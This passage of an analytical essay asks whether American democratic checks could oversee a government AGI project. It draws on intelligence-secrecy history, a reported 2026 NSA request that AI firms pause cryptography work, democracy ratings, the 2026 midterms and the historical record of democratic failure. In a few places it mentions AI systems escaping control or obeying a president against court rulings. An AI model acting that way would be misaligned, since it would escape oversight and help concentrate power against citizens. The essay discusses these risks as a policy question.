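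Dahl's argument applies at least as well to superintelligence. Experts can estimate how likely a system is to escape control, but everyone who would bear the risk should decide whether to accept a 5% chance of disaster to stay ahead of China. Dahl did not think voters already knew enough to decide such questions, and he wanted new ways for them to learn. Wellerstein's history gives some reason to think this is possible, because the boundaries of nuclear secrecy moved many times. In 1954, for example, Congress loosened the rules so that private companies could build reactors.

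### How long the intelligence agencies kept their secrets

The intelligence agencies are probably a closer comparison than the bomb, because they used their secret powers on Americans. The table shows how long four programs stayed secret and how many presidential elections took place before the public learned of them.

| Program | What the agency did | Began | Became public | Presidential elections in between | What exposed it |
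|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | The NSA and its predecessors collected copies of international telegrams | 1945 | 1975 | 7 | Congress and the press |
| COINTELPRO | The FBI spied on political groups and tried to disrupt them | 1956 | 1971 | 4 | Burglars who stole files from an FBI office |
| MINARET | The NSA searched intercepted messages for the names of American activists | 1967 | 1975 | 2 | Congress |
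| Phone records | The NSA collected records of millions of Americans' calls | 2001 | 2013 | 3 | Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor |

The Senate set up the Church Committee, named after its chairman, Frank Church, in January 1975, after the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied illegally on Americans. The committee found that three telegraph companies had been giving the government their customers' messages for 30 years. President Gerald Ford's administration asked the committee not to publish this finding, but it published it anyway. In 2013 the government released documents showing that Church had been on the NSA's MINARET watch list.

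The inquiry led to permanent intelligence committees in both houses of Congress. It also led to a 1978 law that required the government to get warrants from a secret court before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes. These reforms dealt with the worst abuses, and nothing Snowden revealed was as bad as COINTELPRO, in which the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself.

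But the new system did not give voters a say. The secret court had approved the phone records program since 2006, and the intelligence committees knew about it. USA Today reported much of it that year, but the government never confirmed the story. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, thought the public would be shocked but could not reveal what he knew. In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, in an open hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, and Clapper said no. Ordinary courts did not help either. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had monitored them.

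Snowden's documents appeared in newspapers that June. The government's privacy board later found no terrorism investigation in which the phone records had made a concrete difference. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized the program, and Congress ended it. People in all three branches had approved the program in secret, but it lasted only two years once the public could discuss it.

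In every case, correction took years and depended on people who broke the rules or on a Congress able to compel testimony. A project staffed mostly by AI would have fewer people who could leak. If the project gave its leaders a decisive advantage, a committee that began work 12 years later might have no power to make them testify.

### The NSA and the AI companies in 2026

The NSA has already secretly asked AI companies to stop some research. Starting in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work.

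Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, says all three companies paused the research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei is less sure all of them complied. Americans voted in the November 3 midterms without knowing about any of this.

The NSA told the public on December 2 that AI companies had made "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some encryption now in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The agency urged organizations to switch to newer methods. Experts reassured people that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, according to Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026).

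Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. They had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, had reported them promptly, and had consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. The companies did not mention a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. They also declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. Withholding the methods is sensible, but the dates would help the public judge whether the government had waited too long.

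Keeping the weaknesses secret for a few months seems justified, because it gave officials time to prepare advice on how people could protect themselves. VandeHei calls the government's handling "smart, proactive thinking", and Sam Altman said it was right for the government to decide who sees such work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. The US government tried to control the spread of encryption in the 1990s and failed.

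The rules the NSA is now considering are harder to defend as a temporary measure. People doing sensitive cryptography in the AI industry might need security clearances, and the NSA might get a "first look" at important findings. One of Reuters's sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work after the government classified it, similar to the treatment of nuclear physics after 1946. The agency also has a conflict of interest. It both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, so it could gain from leaving a weakness unrepaired. In 2013, newspapers reported, based on Snowden's files, that the NSA had worked to weaken commercial encryption.

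Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. VandeHei adds that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the arrangement is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". The decisions may all have been wise, but voters cannot tell, and companies cannot tell whether the government treats their competitors more leniently. When the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic, a judge could examine the officials' reasons in public and reject them, but outsiders cannot easily do the same when the NSA quietly holds back a model.

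### One project or several?

Aschenbrenner thinks a single government project is inevitable, and he points out that Americans do not restrain their government's nuclear weapons by letting private companies have some too. Forethought replies that the government can supervise AI through contracts and regulation without merging the companies. Its comparison of the two arrangements comes down to this:

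| | One central project | Several competing projects |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Fewer systems to protect and more government help, but a more tempting target that China might attack sooner | More systems to protect, though the government could require or provide strong security for all of them |
| Speed | Pooled chips, but more bureaucracy and less innovation | No pooling, but more innovation and more pressure to neglect safety |
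| Concentration of power | One group with the best AI and close ties to the president | More independent groups, some with the expertise to expose wrongdoing by the others |

A faster project might lengthen the lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use partly for safety. But China might respond to a central project by starting its own, and the lead might not grow. American politicians might also find it hard to pause once they had told the public that everything depended on beating China.

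Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Forethought also puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who thought that chance was much higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a project that could stop when it needed to.

A single project could have rules to limit its power. For example, it might only train the basic models and test their safety, while private companies adapted them and competed to sell the results. Forethought doubts that such rules would hold once the project was powerful enough to ignore them. Companies share their best products because they would otherwise lose customers, but a government project would share its best models only as long as its policy required it.

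However, competition may do less to prevent secrecy than to prevent a monopoly. Three rival telegraph companies gave Americans' messages to the government, and none told the public in 30 years. In 2026, competing AI companies kept the encryption work secret for months. Rivals have much less reason to expose an arrangement they all have with the same agency than to expose one another's faults.

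## How democratic is the United States after 2024?

Congress, the courts and voters would have to restrain any president, company or secret project that gained control of AGI. Expert ratings suggest that Congress and the courts became much weaker as checks on the president in 2025 and recovered a little in 2026. Most political scientists still consider American elections free and fair, and in November 2026 the president's party lost both houses of Congress.

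### How V-Dem turns opinions into a score

The best-known measure of democracy comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. V-Dem asks more than 4,200 scholars and other specialists about more than 600 features of political systems. One question is how likely the legislature would be to investigate illegal acts by the executive. The experts usually answer on a scale from 0 to 4.

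One expert may give a country a 3 where another would give it a 2. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate several countries, or descriptions of imaginary ones. A statistical model uses the overlapping ratings to estimate how strict and how reliable each expert is, and produces a best estimate for each country on each question, with a margin of uncertainty.

V-Dem then combines the answers into a Liberal Democracy Index that runs from 0 to 1. The index has two parts:

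- The electoral part (E) covers clean elections, the right to vote, whether elected officials hold power, freedom of association and freedom of expression.
- The liberal part (L) is the average of three scores, for constraints by the legislature, constraints by the courts, and civil liberties and equality before the law.

The formula is:

Index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

The exponent lowers middling electoral scores, so 0.5 counts as about 0.33. Half of the index comes from multiplying the electoral and liberal parts, so a country needs to do well on both to get a high score. A country with a perfect electoral score and no liberal protections would get only 0.25.

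In 2025 the United States scored 0.74 on the electoral part, which the exponent reduces to 0.62, and 0.75 on the liberal part. The formula gives 0.16 + 0.19 + 0.23 = 0.58. V-Dem, which uses unrounded figures, published 0.57.

### The fall in 2025

That score was 0.79 in 2023 and 0.75 in 2024. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls the 2025 drop the largest one-year drop in American history, based on data going back to 1789. The drop returned the country to its 1965 level and moved it from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. A decline of that size took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about a decade in Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

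| Part of the index | Score in 2023 or 2024 | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints by the legislature | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Civil liberties and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Constraints by the courts | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Clean elections, voting rights and elected officials | No change | No change |

Legislative constraints on the executive fell the most, by 29%, which V-Dem rounds to a third. The score for whether Congress investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 to 2.3 out of 4. President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. Trump also dismissed the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies, whose job is to look for wrongdoing inside the government.

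Congress kept all its legal powers in 2025, but its Republican majorities mostly chose not to use them against a Republican president. V-Dem rates what a legislature does, so a new majority could reverse some of the decline quickly. But earlier presidents also had majorities from their own party, and the 2025 score was the lowest in more than 100 years.

Elections look unaffected in the table partly because V-Dem rates them only in election years. The 2025 scores carry over the ratings of the 2024 elections, which V-Dem considers free and fair. Its next annual report will be the first to cover the 2026 midterms.

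The rank of 51st is imprecise. The American score has a standard deviation of 0.054, and countries ranked from about 42nd to 62nd have scores within one standard deviation of it. The one-year drop of 0.18 in the score is much clearer, since it is more than three standard deviations.

V-Dem also stopped classifying the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. The country fell just short of one requirement, a score above 0.8 on the liberal part. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators warn in a commentary published with the report that such dividing lines are arbitrary. They also find some of the report's language inflated and its account of worldwide decline overstated. But they endorse the data and call the American decline "the big story" of the year.

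### What political scientists think

Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, has asked political scientists at American universities several times a year since 2017 to rate the country's democracy from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025, the month after Trump returned to office, and to 53 in April, the lowest the group had recorded.

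Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that the average rating of American democracy had recovered to 60 by July 2026, when 568 political scientists took part. The same experts gave Mexico 60, Poland 63, Britain 83 and Canada 88. They had given 93 to a description of a strong democracy and 47 to a description of an illiberal one, where the checks on power are partly compromised.

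The July survey also asked which of four descriptions best fits the United States now, and how likely each is to fit in 2032:

| Description | Share of experts who chose it for 2026 | Average probability for 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Free and fair elections, strong checks on power | 3% | 24% |
| Free and fair elections, moderate checks | 55% | 41% |
| Unfair, tilted elections and weak checks | 41% | 27% |
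| Voters cannot remove those in power, and there are no real checks | 1% | 8% |

So the experts gave about a one in three chance that the country will not have fair elections in 2032. AI developers expect very powerful AI well before then. The experts' forecasts have tended to be too pessimistic, and Bright Line Watch corrects for this in some of its other forecasts, so the true chance may be lower. But the question did not ask them to consider what AGI might do.

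Their expectations for 2032 depend heavily on who wins the 2028 presidential election. On average they expected a rating of 72 if a Democrat wins, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement wins. If AGI arrives around 2028, the winner might be the first president to govern with it for a full term.

Other organizations also find a decline. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that promotes democracy, put American democracy at its lowest level in 50 years of measurement, as Schmitz (2026) reported in *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds*. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, lowered the US rating for 2025. In its *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) for July to October 2026, it rated one of eight areas as stable, five as under pressure and two as serious concerns.

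### The November 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms tested the electoral system, which V-Dem had not been able to rate again in 2025. *The 2026 US Midterms* (Kenworthy, 2026) describes many attempts by the Trump administration to prevent early voting, block certain voters, prosecute election workers and have some results thrown out. Courts ruled against the administration in all 30 cases, and Republican presidents had appointed many of the judges. The Supreme Court refused an emergency request to set aside 20,000 ballots in California. State governments run American elections, and several had prepared to resist any intimidation of voters.

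Election day went fairly smoothly. About 49% of eligible voters took part, the highest share in a midterm since the 1940s. Democrats won about 57% of the seats in the House and 55% in the Senate.

The administration's allies had also tried to protect the Republican majority by redrawing districts. In North Carolina, Republican legislators drew a map meant to give their party 11 of 14 seats, but Democrats looked likely to win 10. The Republicans had spread their voters thinly to win more districts, so a large swing put at risk seats that would otherwise have been safe.

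Before the midterm, Trump suggested that he might call a defeat rigged, but afterwards he accepted the results and congratulated the Democrats. Sides and Lee (2026) report in *What the midterm showed about American democracy* that losing candidates generally conceded too, although some very close races were still undecided when they wrote.

Voters were satisfied too. Van Green (2026), in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, reports that nearly all people who voted for Democrats, and 81% of those who voted for Republicans, were confident that their own vote was counted accurately. In July, only 25% of Republicans had told Bright Line Watch that American elections were free of pervasive fraud. The questions differ, and people often trust their own polling place more than the national system, but Republican voters do not seem to have broadly rejected the election after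 their party's defeat.

### Did American democracy pass the test?

Michael McFaul, a Stanford political scientist and former ambassador to Russia, thinks American democracy has survived. In *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* (2026), he calls Trump's second term one of the biggest assaults on democratic institutions in the country's history. He credits the courts, the press and millions of protesters with resisting the assault until voters could end it. He now expects any further attempt by Trump to undermine democratic institutions to fail.

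Frances Lee, also a political scientist, had been less worried. In September she predicted an ordinary midterm, and she later told John Sides that she should have been more optimistic. Republicans lost almost exactly as many seats as a president's party has usually lost when his approval rating was between about 35% and 39%. In her view, the midterm checked an unpopular president as midterms usually do.

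In *The Midterm Results Are Not a Clean Bill of Health*, Saskia Brechenmacher (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, agrees that voters can still punish a president, but she doubts that midterm voters were defending democracy. Fuel prices, the economy and the war against Iran had turned many of Trump's supporters against him, and she thinks it would be risky to count on the same combination next time. Oversight inside the executive branch remains weak, and the Justice Department is still heavily politicized. She also notes that research on other countries suggests a change of power at one election rarely repairs an established democracy that has begun to break down.

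Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who study authoritarian governments, wrote in October that the United States had become a competitive authoritarian state. In such a state the opposition can compete, but the government tilts elections in its favor and faces only weak checks. The midterms do not quite refute this, since such governments sometimes lose. But the government lost 30 of 30 court cases and both houses of Congress, which is hard to reconcile with an election it had seriously tilted.

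McFaul seems too confident about the next two years, though. From January 2027 the new majorities can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and refuse to fund programs, but they fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto or remove a president from office. Trump will still command the armed forces, issue pardons and direct the agencies that buy AI.

If a more assertive Congress brought legislative constraints back to 0.86 and nothing else changed, the American score would rise by only about 0.05, to roughly 0.62, according to a rough estimate using V-Dem's formula. Most of the decline since 2023 would remain, especially in freedom of expression and civil liberties.

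### Are the experts biased?

American political scientists mostly lean Democratic, and the administration has put financial pressure on the universities where they work, so some might rate democracy lower just because they dislike the president. Politics certainly affects ordinary voters' ratings, since supporters of each party have rated democracy higher when their party held the White House. In February and March 2026, Republicans rated it 64 and Democrats 45. In July, as a Democratic victory came to look more likely, the ratings were 59 and 50. Democrats now rate democracy in 2024 at 52, although they rated it 62 at the time.

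Andrew Little and Anne Meng made a broader criticism in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They examined measures that do not depend on experts' opinions, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic as news about threats to democracy spread. Leaders might also have switched to subtler ways of undermining democracy that these measures miss, but Little and Meng thought the existing evidence did not justify assuming this.

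V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that easily counted facts cover only part of what democracy means. A government can intimidate newspapers, ignore the legislature and fill the courts with loyalists while still holding elections that it sometimes loses. Counting also requires judgment about what qualifies as a multiparty election or an attack on a journalist. They found little evidence that growing pessimism among experts explained the decline.

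The dispute casts less doubt on the decline in the United States than on the global trend. The four V-Dem investigators who criticize their colleagues' report share some of Little and Meng's doubts about global trends, noting that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in 2025 and that the world average fell only from 0.374 to 0.372. But they still report a very large fall in the American score.

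Dislike of Trump cannot easily explain that fall, because the experts disliked him in his first term too. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) records that the average never went below 60 then, compared with 53 in April 2025. It has since risen while he remained in office. The changes also match events:

- The share of experts who said that courts effectively limit the executive rose from 18% to 32% between September 2025 and early 2026. In that period the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs.
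- The share who said that officeholders do not use the military for political ends rose from 20% to 45%, after the National Guard left several cities.

The experts and other forecasters have been too gloomy about some things. Users of the prediction site Metaculus expected the Bright Line Watch average to be 50 at the end of 2025, but it was 60 until the American raid on Venezuela in January 2026. Before the midterms, they predicted 51 for the end of 2026.

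Bright Line Watch and Metaculus also track 37 possible events, with written rules for deciding whether each has happened. By August 2026, 11 had happened in 2025–2026, including pardons for at least ten people connected to the president, White House orders to target his critics, and a court finding part of the executive branch in contempt. This method leaves less room for opinion than a score out of 100, but it can produce odd results, such as counting a former vice admiral's decision to run for Congress less than six months after she left active duty.

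The ratings are probably right that checks on the president weakened a lot in 2025, but they are less reliable about exactly how much and about what will happen next.

### Is a strong president undemocratic?

Many Trump supporters would accept most of the facts in these reports and reject the conclusion. Voters chose Trump in 2024 after he promised to take control of the federal bureaucracy. Article II of the Constitution gives the executive power to the president, so on this view officials who resist an elected president are the ones escaping democratic control. Congress also has a right to support a president it agrees with. Voters who dislike the result can elect a different Congress, as they did in 2026.

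The legal version of this argument is the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control the whole executive branch. Nord and colleagues call it "a fringe constitutional doctrine", but the Supreme Court accepted a central part of it in 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overturned a 1935 decision that had stopped presidents from dismissing the heads of independent agencies at will. Nine in ten of the experts in the July survey considered the ruling a threat to democracy. Critics and defenders of the president therefore disagree about both the facts and whether a democracy should let officials operate independently of the person voters elected.

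Tariffs are a good example. After the Supreme Court restricted Trump's tariffs, he imposed a new one under a different law. V-Dem describes this as circumventing the court. A defender could say that he obeyed the ruling and used a power that Congress had given him.

This defense works well for dismissing agency heads and issuing executive orders, but much less well for other actions that lowered the ratings. Trump publicly told his attorney general to prosecute his political enemies, and a federal judge dismissed the cases against two of them, James Comey and Letitia James. Four federal judges found that his orders against law firms violated the Constitution. A mandate to govern does not include breaking the law. His attempts to change voting rules by executive order particularly weaken the defense, because it relies on voters being able to choose differently next time.

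If Congress created an independent agency to supervise AGI, the Slaughter ruling might let the president dismiss its leaders. But the court protected a governor of the Federal Reserve from dismissal, so some exceptions remain possible.

### What the ratings can say about a government with AGI

The ratings show that the safeguards Americans would rely on can weaken quickly even without AI. Congress, which would have to authorize, fund and investigate a government AGI project, weakened the most, though it kept its formal powers. A president with a friendly majority in Congress could probably get through the first months of AGI with very little scrutiny, unless that majority cared more about AI than about party loyalty.

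They also show that elections survived the loss of other checks, at least for two years. But voters could not correct what happened in early 2025 until November 2026, and the new Congress does not take office until January 2027. That delay was bearable because the administration had not gained the power to ignore the result.

The ratings omit several things that would matter most. Bright Line Watch asks experts to rate the country on 35 principles, but none covers who gives instructions to AI systems or whether those systems would refuse an illegal order. A country could score well on judicial independence while its army bought machines that obeyed only the president. The court rulings of 2025 and 2026 worked because officials eventually carried most of them out. A high score for the courts reflects that cooperation, but it doesn't show whether AI systems that replaced those officials would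 also carry out court rulings.

Experts can also rate only what they know about. They could not have counted the phone records program against the United States while it was secret, and they would not be able to account for a secret AGI project either.

Finally, the forecasts assume a fairly familiar world. In August, Metaculus users gave a 45% chance that Trump or another official would tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027 or 2028. The political scientists and AI forecasting systems gave 11% to 24%. If AI that obeyed the president had replaced human officers, such an instruction would be far more dangerous than the forecasters probably had in mind.

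V-Dem rates each year after it ends, and it published its scores for 2025 in March 2026. If a president used AGI to escape oversight early in 2028, V-Dem's scores would probably not reflect it until March 2029, two months after the next president was due to take office.

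## How often do established democracies fail, and does that record apply to AI?

Other countries' histories give a rough idea of how likely the United States is to stop being a democracy, which the fall in its ratings in 2025 does not show by itself. Rich, long-established democracies have hardly ever failed, but most democracies that started to backslide seriously did fail, at least for a while. All these countries needed their citizens as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so their history may be a poor guide to a country where AI does that work.

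### Rich democracies

Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, classified 135 countries as democracies or dictatorships in each year from about 1950 to 1990. They then compared the countries' income per person, in 1985 dollars adjusted for differences in prices. The risk that a democracy would fall dropped steadily as income rose:

| Income per person | Years democracies spent at this level | Democracies that fell | Risk per year |
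|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| $2,001–4,000 | 334 | 12 | 3.6% |
| $4,001–6,000 | 220 | 3 | 1.4% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

Argentina was the richest democracy to fall, with an income of $6,055 per person in 1975, the year before its army took power. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that income, and none of them collapsed. American income was about $18,000 per person by 1990.

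Przeworski and Limongi suggest that democracy is more secure in rich countries because a would-be dictator has less to gain there. Political groups can accept election results, which give each of them some share of the country's income, or fight to set up a dictatorship and take everything. Fighting destroys wealth, which a rich country takes longer to rebuild, and extra money matters less to people who already have plenty.

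A record without failures does not prove there was no risk. If the true risk had been 0.4% a year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of getting through 736 years without a collapse. That risk adds up to about 8% over 20 years.

Researchers also disagree about why rich democracies last. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, argue that historical differences made some countries both rich and democratic. Once they allow for these differences, the link between income and democracy disappears. If they are right, getting richer through AI would not by itself make a democracy more likely to last. Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development and the International System*, concludes that development does stabilize democracies, but how much depends on other conditions.

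Daniel Treisman, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated the risk for individual countries. His model in *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) uses income, economic growth, years of democracy, past breakdowns and how democratic the neighboring countries are, among other things. For the United States, the estimate depends on how he measures democracy:

| Measure | What counts as failure | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
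|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House | Losing the rating "free" | 0.6% | 6% |
| V-Dem | No longer an electoral democracy | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Polity, a database of political systems | A score below 6 on a scale from -10 to 10 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy | No longer holding competitive elections | 0.00002% | 0.0002% |

The largest of these figures is 30,000 times the smallest, and Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, but he is more confident that the risk is very low. On the Polity measure, Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to stop being a democracy than the United States was in 2018. The American economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year for the United States to face the same risk as Chile in 1972, the year before its coup. The published version of his paper, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), again rates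 the American risk as extremely low.

But the same model estimated only about a 5% risk for Germany in the year before Adolf Hitler came to power, and 11% for Chile. Democracies can fail despite a low estimate, partly because the model omits things that are hard to measure. For example, Treisman could not find a reliable measure of how polarized each society was. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older theories of democratic stability, which paid more attention to history, would have highlighted the danger in the United States.

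Richer democracies have also failed since Przeworski and Limongi wrote. Freedom House and V-Dem both stopped counting Hungary as a democracy in 2018, when it was roughly twice as rich as Argentina was in 1975. Treisman still found no failure at an income per person above about $26,000 in 2011 dollars, or after more than 52 years of democracy, except under foreign occupation. The United States had an income per person of $55,000 in 2018 and, by Polity's count, 218 years of democracy. Polity's researchers stopped classifying it as a democracy in 2020, but Treisman rejects that decision as inconsistent with their rules.

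### When backsliding has already begun

Democracies already in serious decline fail much more often. V-Dem's *U-turns*, a policy brief from January 2025, counts 64 episodes since 1994 in which a democracy became significantly less democratic. The outcome was known in 49 of these, and democracy broke down in 41 (84%). Breakdown means the country became an autocracy, though it may have kept holding elections.

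Democracy returned after 54% of these breakdowns, usually because the opposition united, courts stayed independent or large protests continued. Countries that recovered acted early, and their backsliding lasted about five years on average. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy had returned to its earlier level after more than ten years of decline.

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) examined 44 recoveries since 1900 in countries that had started as democracies. In 39 of them, the country became an autocracy before it recovered. A few years of autocracy are normally bad but reversible, though they might be irreversible if the government gained superintelligence during that time.

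Treisman's 0.04% is the risk in a single year for a country with America's income and history, while V-Dem's 84% is the failure rate among countries that were already declining badly, so the two figures are compatible. After 2025, the United States may be one of those declining countries. But 84% is probably far too high for it, since rich, long-established democracies tend to be more resilient. V-Dem also counts an episode only once the decline is substantial, so it doesn't include small declines that soon stopped as successes.

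The brief named the United States, Brazil and Poland as democracies that had recently stopped backsliding before it led to breakdown. Trump returned to office the month the brief came out, and the American score fell sharply that year.

Other recoveries have been short too. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examines countries that have gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994. Nearly 90% lost the level of democracy they had regained within five years. Only Mali and Malawi kept it for five years, and neither was still a democracy in the sixth. Before 1994, about 82% of recoveries lasted at least five years. Bianchi and colleagues blame officials left over from the old government, new leaders who want to keep the powers they inherit, and a world that has become more tolerant of autocracy.

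### Poland, Brazil and Hungary

Poland's Law and Justice party took control of public broadcasting and put its own judges on the Constitutional Tribunal after it won power in 2015. It lost power after the 2023 election, but the tribunal and a president allied with the party obstructed the new government's efforts to undo these changes. In 2025 voters elected another president backed by the party, so the government still faced an opposing president with veto power.

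In Brazil, the number of military personnel in senior government posts rose by 438 under President Jair Bolsonaro. He narrowly lost the 2022 election. Many of his supporters believed his false claims of fraud, and some attacked government buildings in January 2023. Bianchi and colleagues found that the country was still deeply polarized two years after his defeat.

Hungary's election in April 2026 is the most surprising recovery so far. Viktor Orbán had been prime minister since 2010, well past V-Dem's ten-year limit. His party, Fidesz, lost to Péter Magyar's new Tisza party, and Orbán conceded that night, as Sasipornkarn and Janjevic (2026) reported in *Hungary election*. Orbán's voting system, which gives the winner many extra seats, gave Fidesz 135 of the 199 seats for 54% of the vote in 2022 and Tisza 141 seats for 53% in 2026.

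Carothers (2026, *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*) sees Hungarian politics under Magyar's new government at its most hopeful moment in decades. Unlike the Polish government, Magyar's has enough seats to change the constitution alone. It closed an office that Fidesz had used to intimidate civic groups and set up an agency to recover stolen public money, a task Carothers expects to be slow and difficult. It also limited prime ministers to eight years in office and applied the limit to Orbán retroactively (Bayer, 2026, *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*). Heitzer (2026, *Ungarn*) describes Magyar as using Orbán's own methods to take apart his system and force his loyalists out of office, including the state president.

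A government that needs sweeping powers to restore checks and balances may not want to give them up. Szijarto (2026) warns in *Will Hungary’s Liberation From Orbán Lead to Lasting Democratization?* that Tisza, Hungary's governing party, must use its majority cautiously. Its leader, Magyar, has promised to reform the voting system that gave him so much power, and whether he does will be a good test of his willingness to give it up.

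Hungarian voters were still able to remove Orbán after he had spent 16 years entrenching himself. It is not yet clear whether Hungary will return to its earlier level of democracy, and V-Dem has not published scores for 2026. The result also complicates the record of rich democracies. Przeworski and Limongi's definition of democracy depends on whether rulers can lose an election and leave office, as Orbán did, so by their definition Hungary may have remained a democracy throughout.

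### Does winning a contest change the winner?

None of these countries was competing to dominate the world. In *The Garrison State* (1941), the political scientist Harold Lasswell argued that such competition could change a country's government, because constant danger of war might make "specialists on violence" the most powerful group in society. Bombers had exposed civilians to attack, so governments would organize everybody's work around defense and use propaganda to keep up morale. Legislatures and competitive elections would lose importance, though rulers would keep talking about democracy. Lasswell offered this as a possible future that people might still prevent.

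The United States then spent more than 40 years in a military rivalry with the Soviet Union without becoming a garrison state. In his book *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), the Princeton political scientist Aaron Friedberg attributes this to Americans' distrust of strong government, the Constitution's division of power, and resistance from businesses and taxpayers to what the military planners wanted. Congress rejected President Truman's plan for universal military training, and the government ended the draft in 1973. Military spending fell from about 14% of the economy in 1953 to under 5% in the late 1970s. Private companies made most of the weapons. Friedberg thinks this restraint helped the United States win, because the Soviet Union exhausted itself maintaining a far more burdensome state.

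The presidency did become more powerful, though. Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without asking Congress, and Congress has not declared war since 1942. In 1973 a Senate committee found that the country had been under a declared national emergency for 40 years, and that 470 laws gave presidents extra powers in emergencies. Congress tightened these rules, but Trump still used a 1977 emergency-powers law for many of his 2025 tariffs. *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* lists this kind of growth in executive power as one of four known threats to democracy, along with polarization, inequality and conflict over who belongs to the nation.

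Victory itself did little obvious harm to democracy. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million two years later. British voters removed Winston Churchill less than three months after Germany surrendered. American military spending fell by about half as a share of the economy between the mid-1980s and 2000. Lasswell was wrong about society as a whole but partly right about its leaders, since presidents kept much of the power they had gained.

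America's nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is the closest precedent for winning the AI race, and Truman kept the country democratic throughout it. But a president could use superintelligence to search citizens' messages, collect taxes and replace police officers, none of which atomic bombs can do.

Friedberg's explanation also depends on the government needing people's cooperation. Parents could object to the draft, taxpayers could object to the cost, and companies could refuse to let officials plan their production. A government with AI soldiers and AI factories would need much less from parents and taxpayers. It would still need the AI companies, unless it took them over.

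### What past cases can say about AI

In Treisman's model, the estimated risk of democratic failure depends heavily on what kind of wealth AI creates. If AI made the United States ten times richer and this worked like ordinary growth, the Polity version of the model would put the yearly risk at about a quarter of its present level, or roughly 1 in 10,000. The model has no variable for whether people or machines produced the income.

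But if income from AI worked like income from oil, which spares rulers from bargaining with taxpayers, it might make democracy less safe. In Treisman's estimates using Freedom House ratings, ten times as much oil and gas income per person roughly doubles the risk of failure. He found no statistically significant effect with the other measures of democracy. Przeworski and Limongi's data can't be used to test this because they exclude six countries that got at least half of their income from oil.

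These estimates describe the risk if whatever protected democracies in the past continues to protect them. The total risk also depends on how likely AI is to remove that protection, and on what happens if it does. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that AI removes it within ten years, and a 30% chance that democracy then breaks down. Using Treisman's Polity estimate of 0.4% for the other 90% of cases, the total is:

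0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.4%

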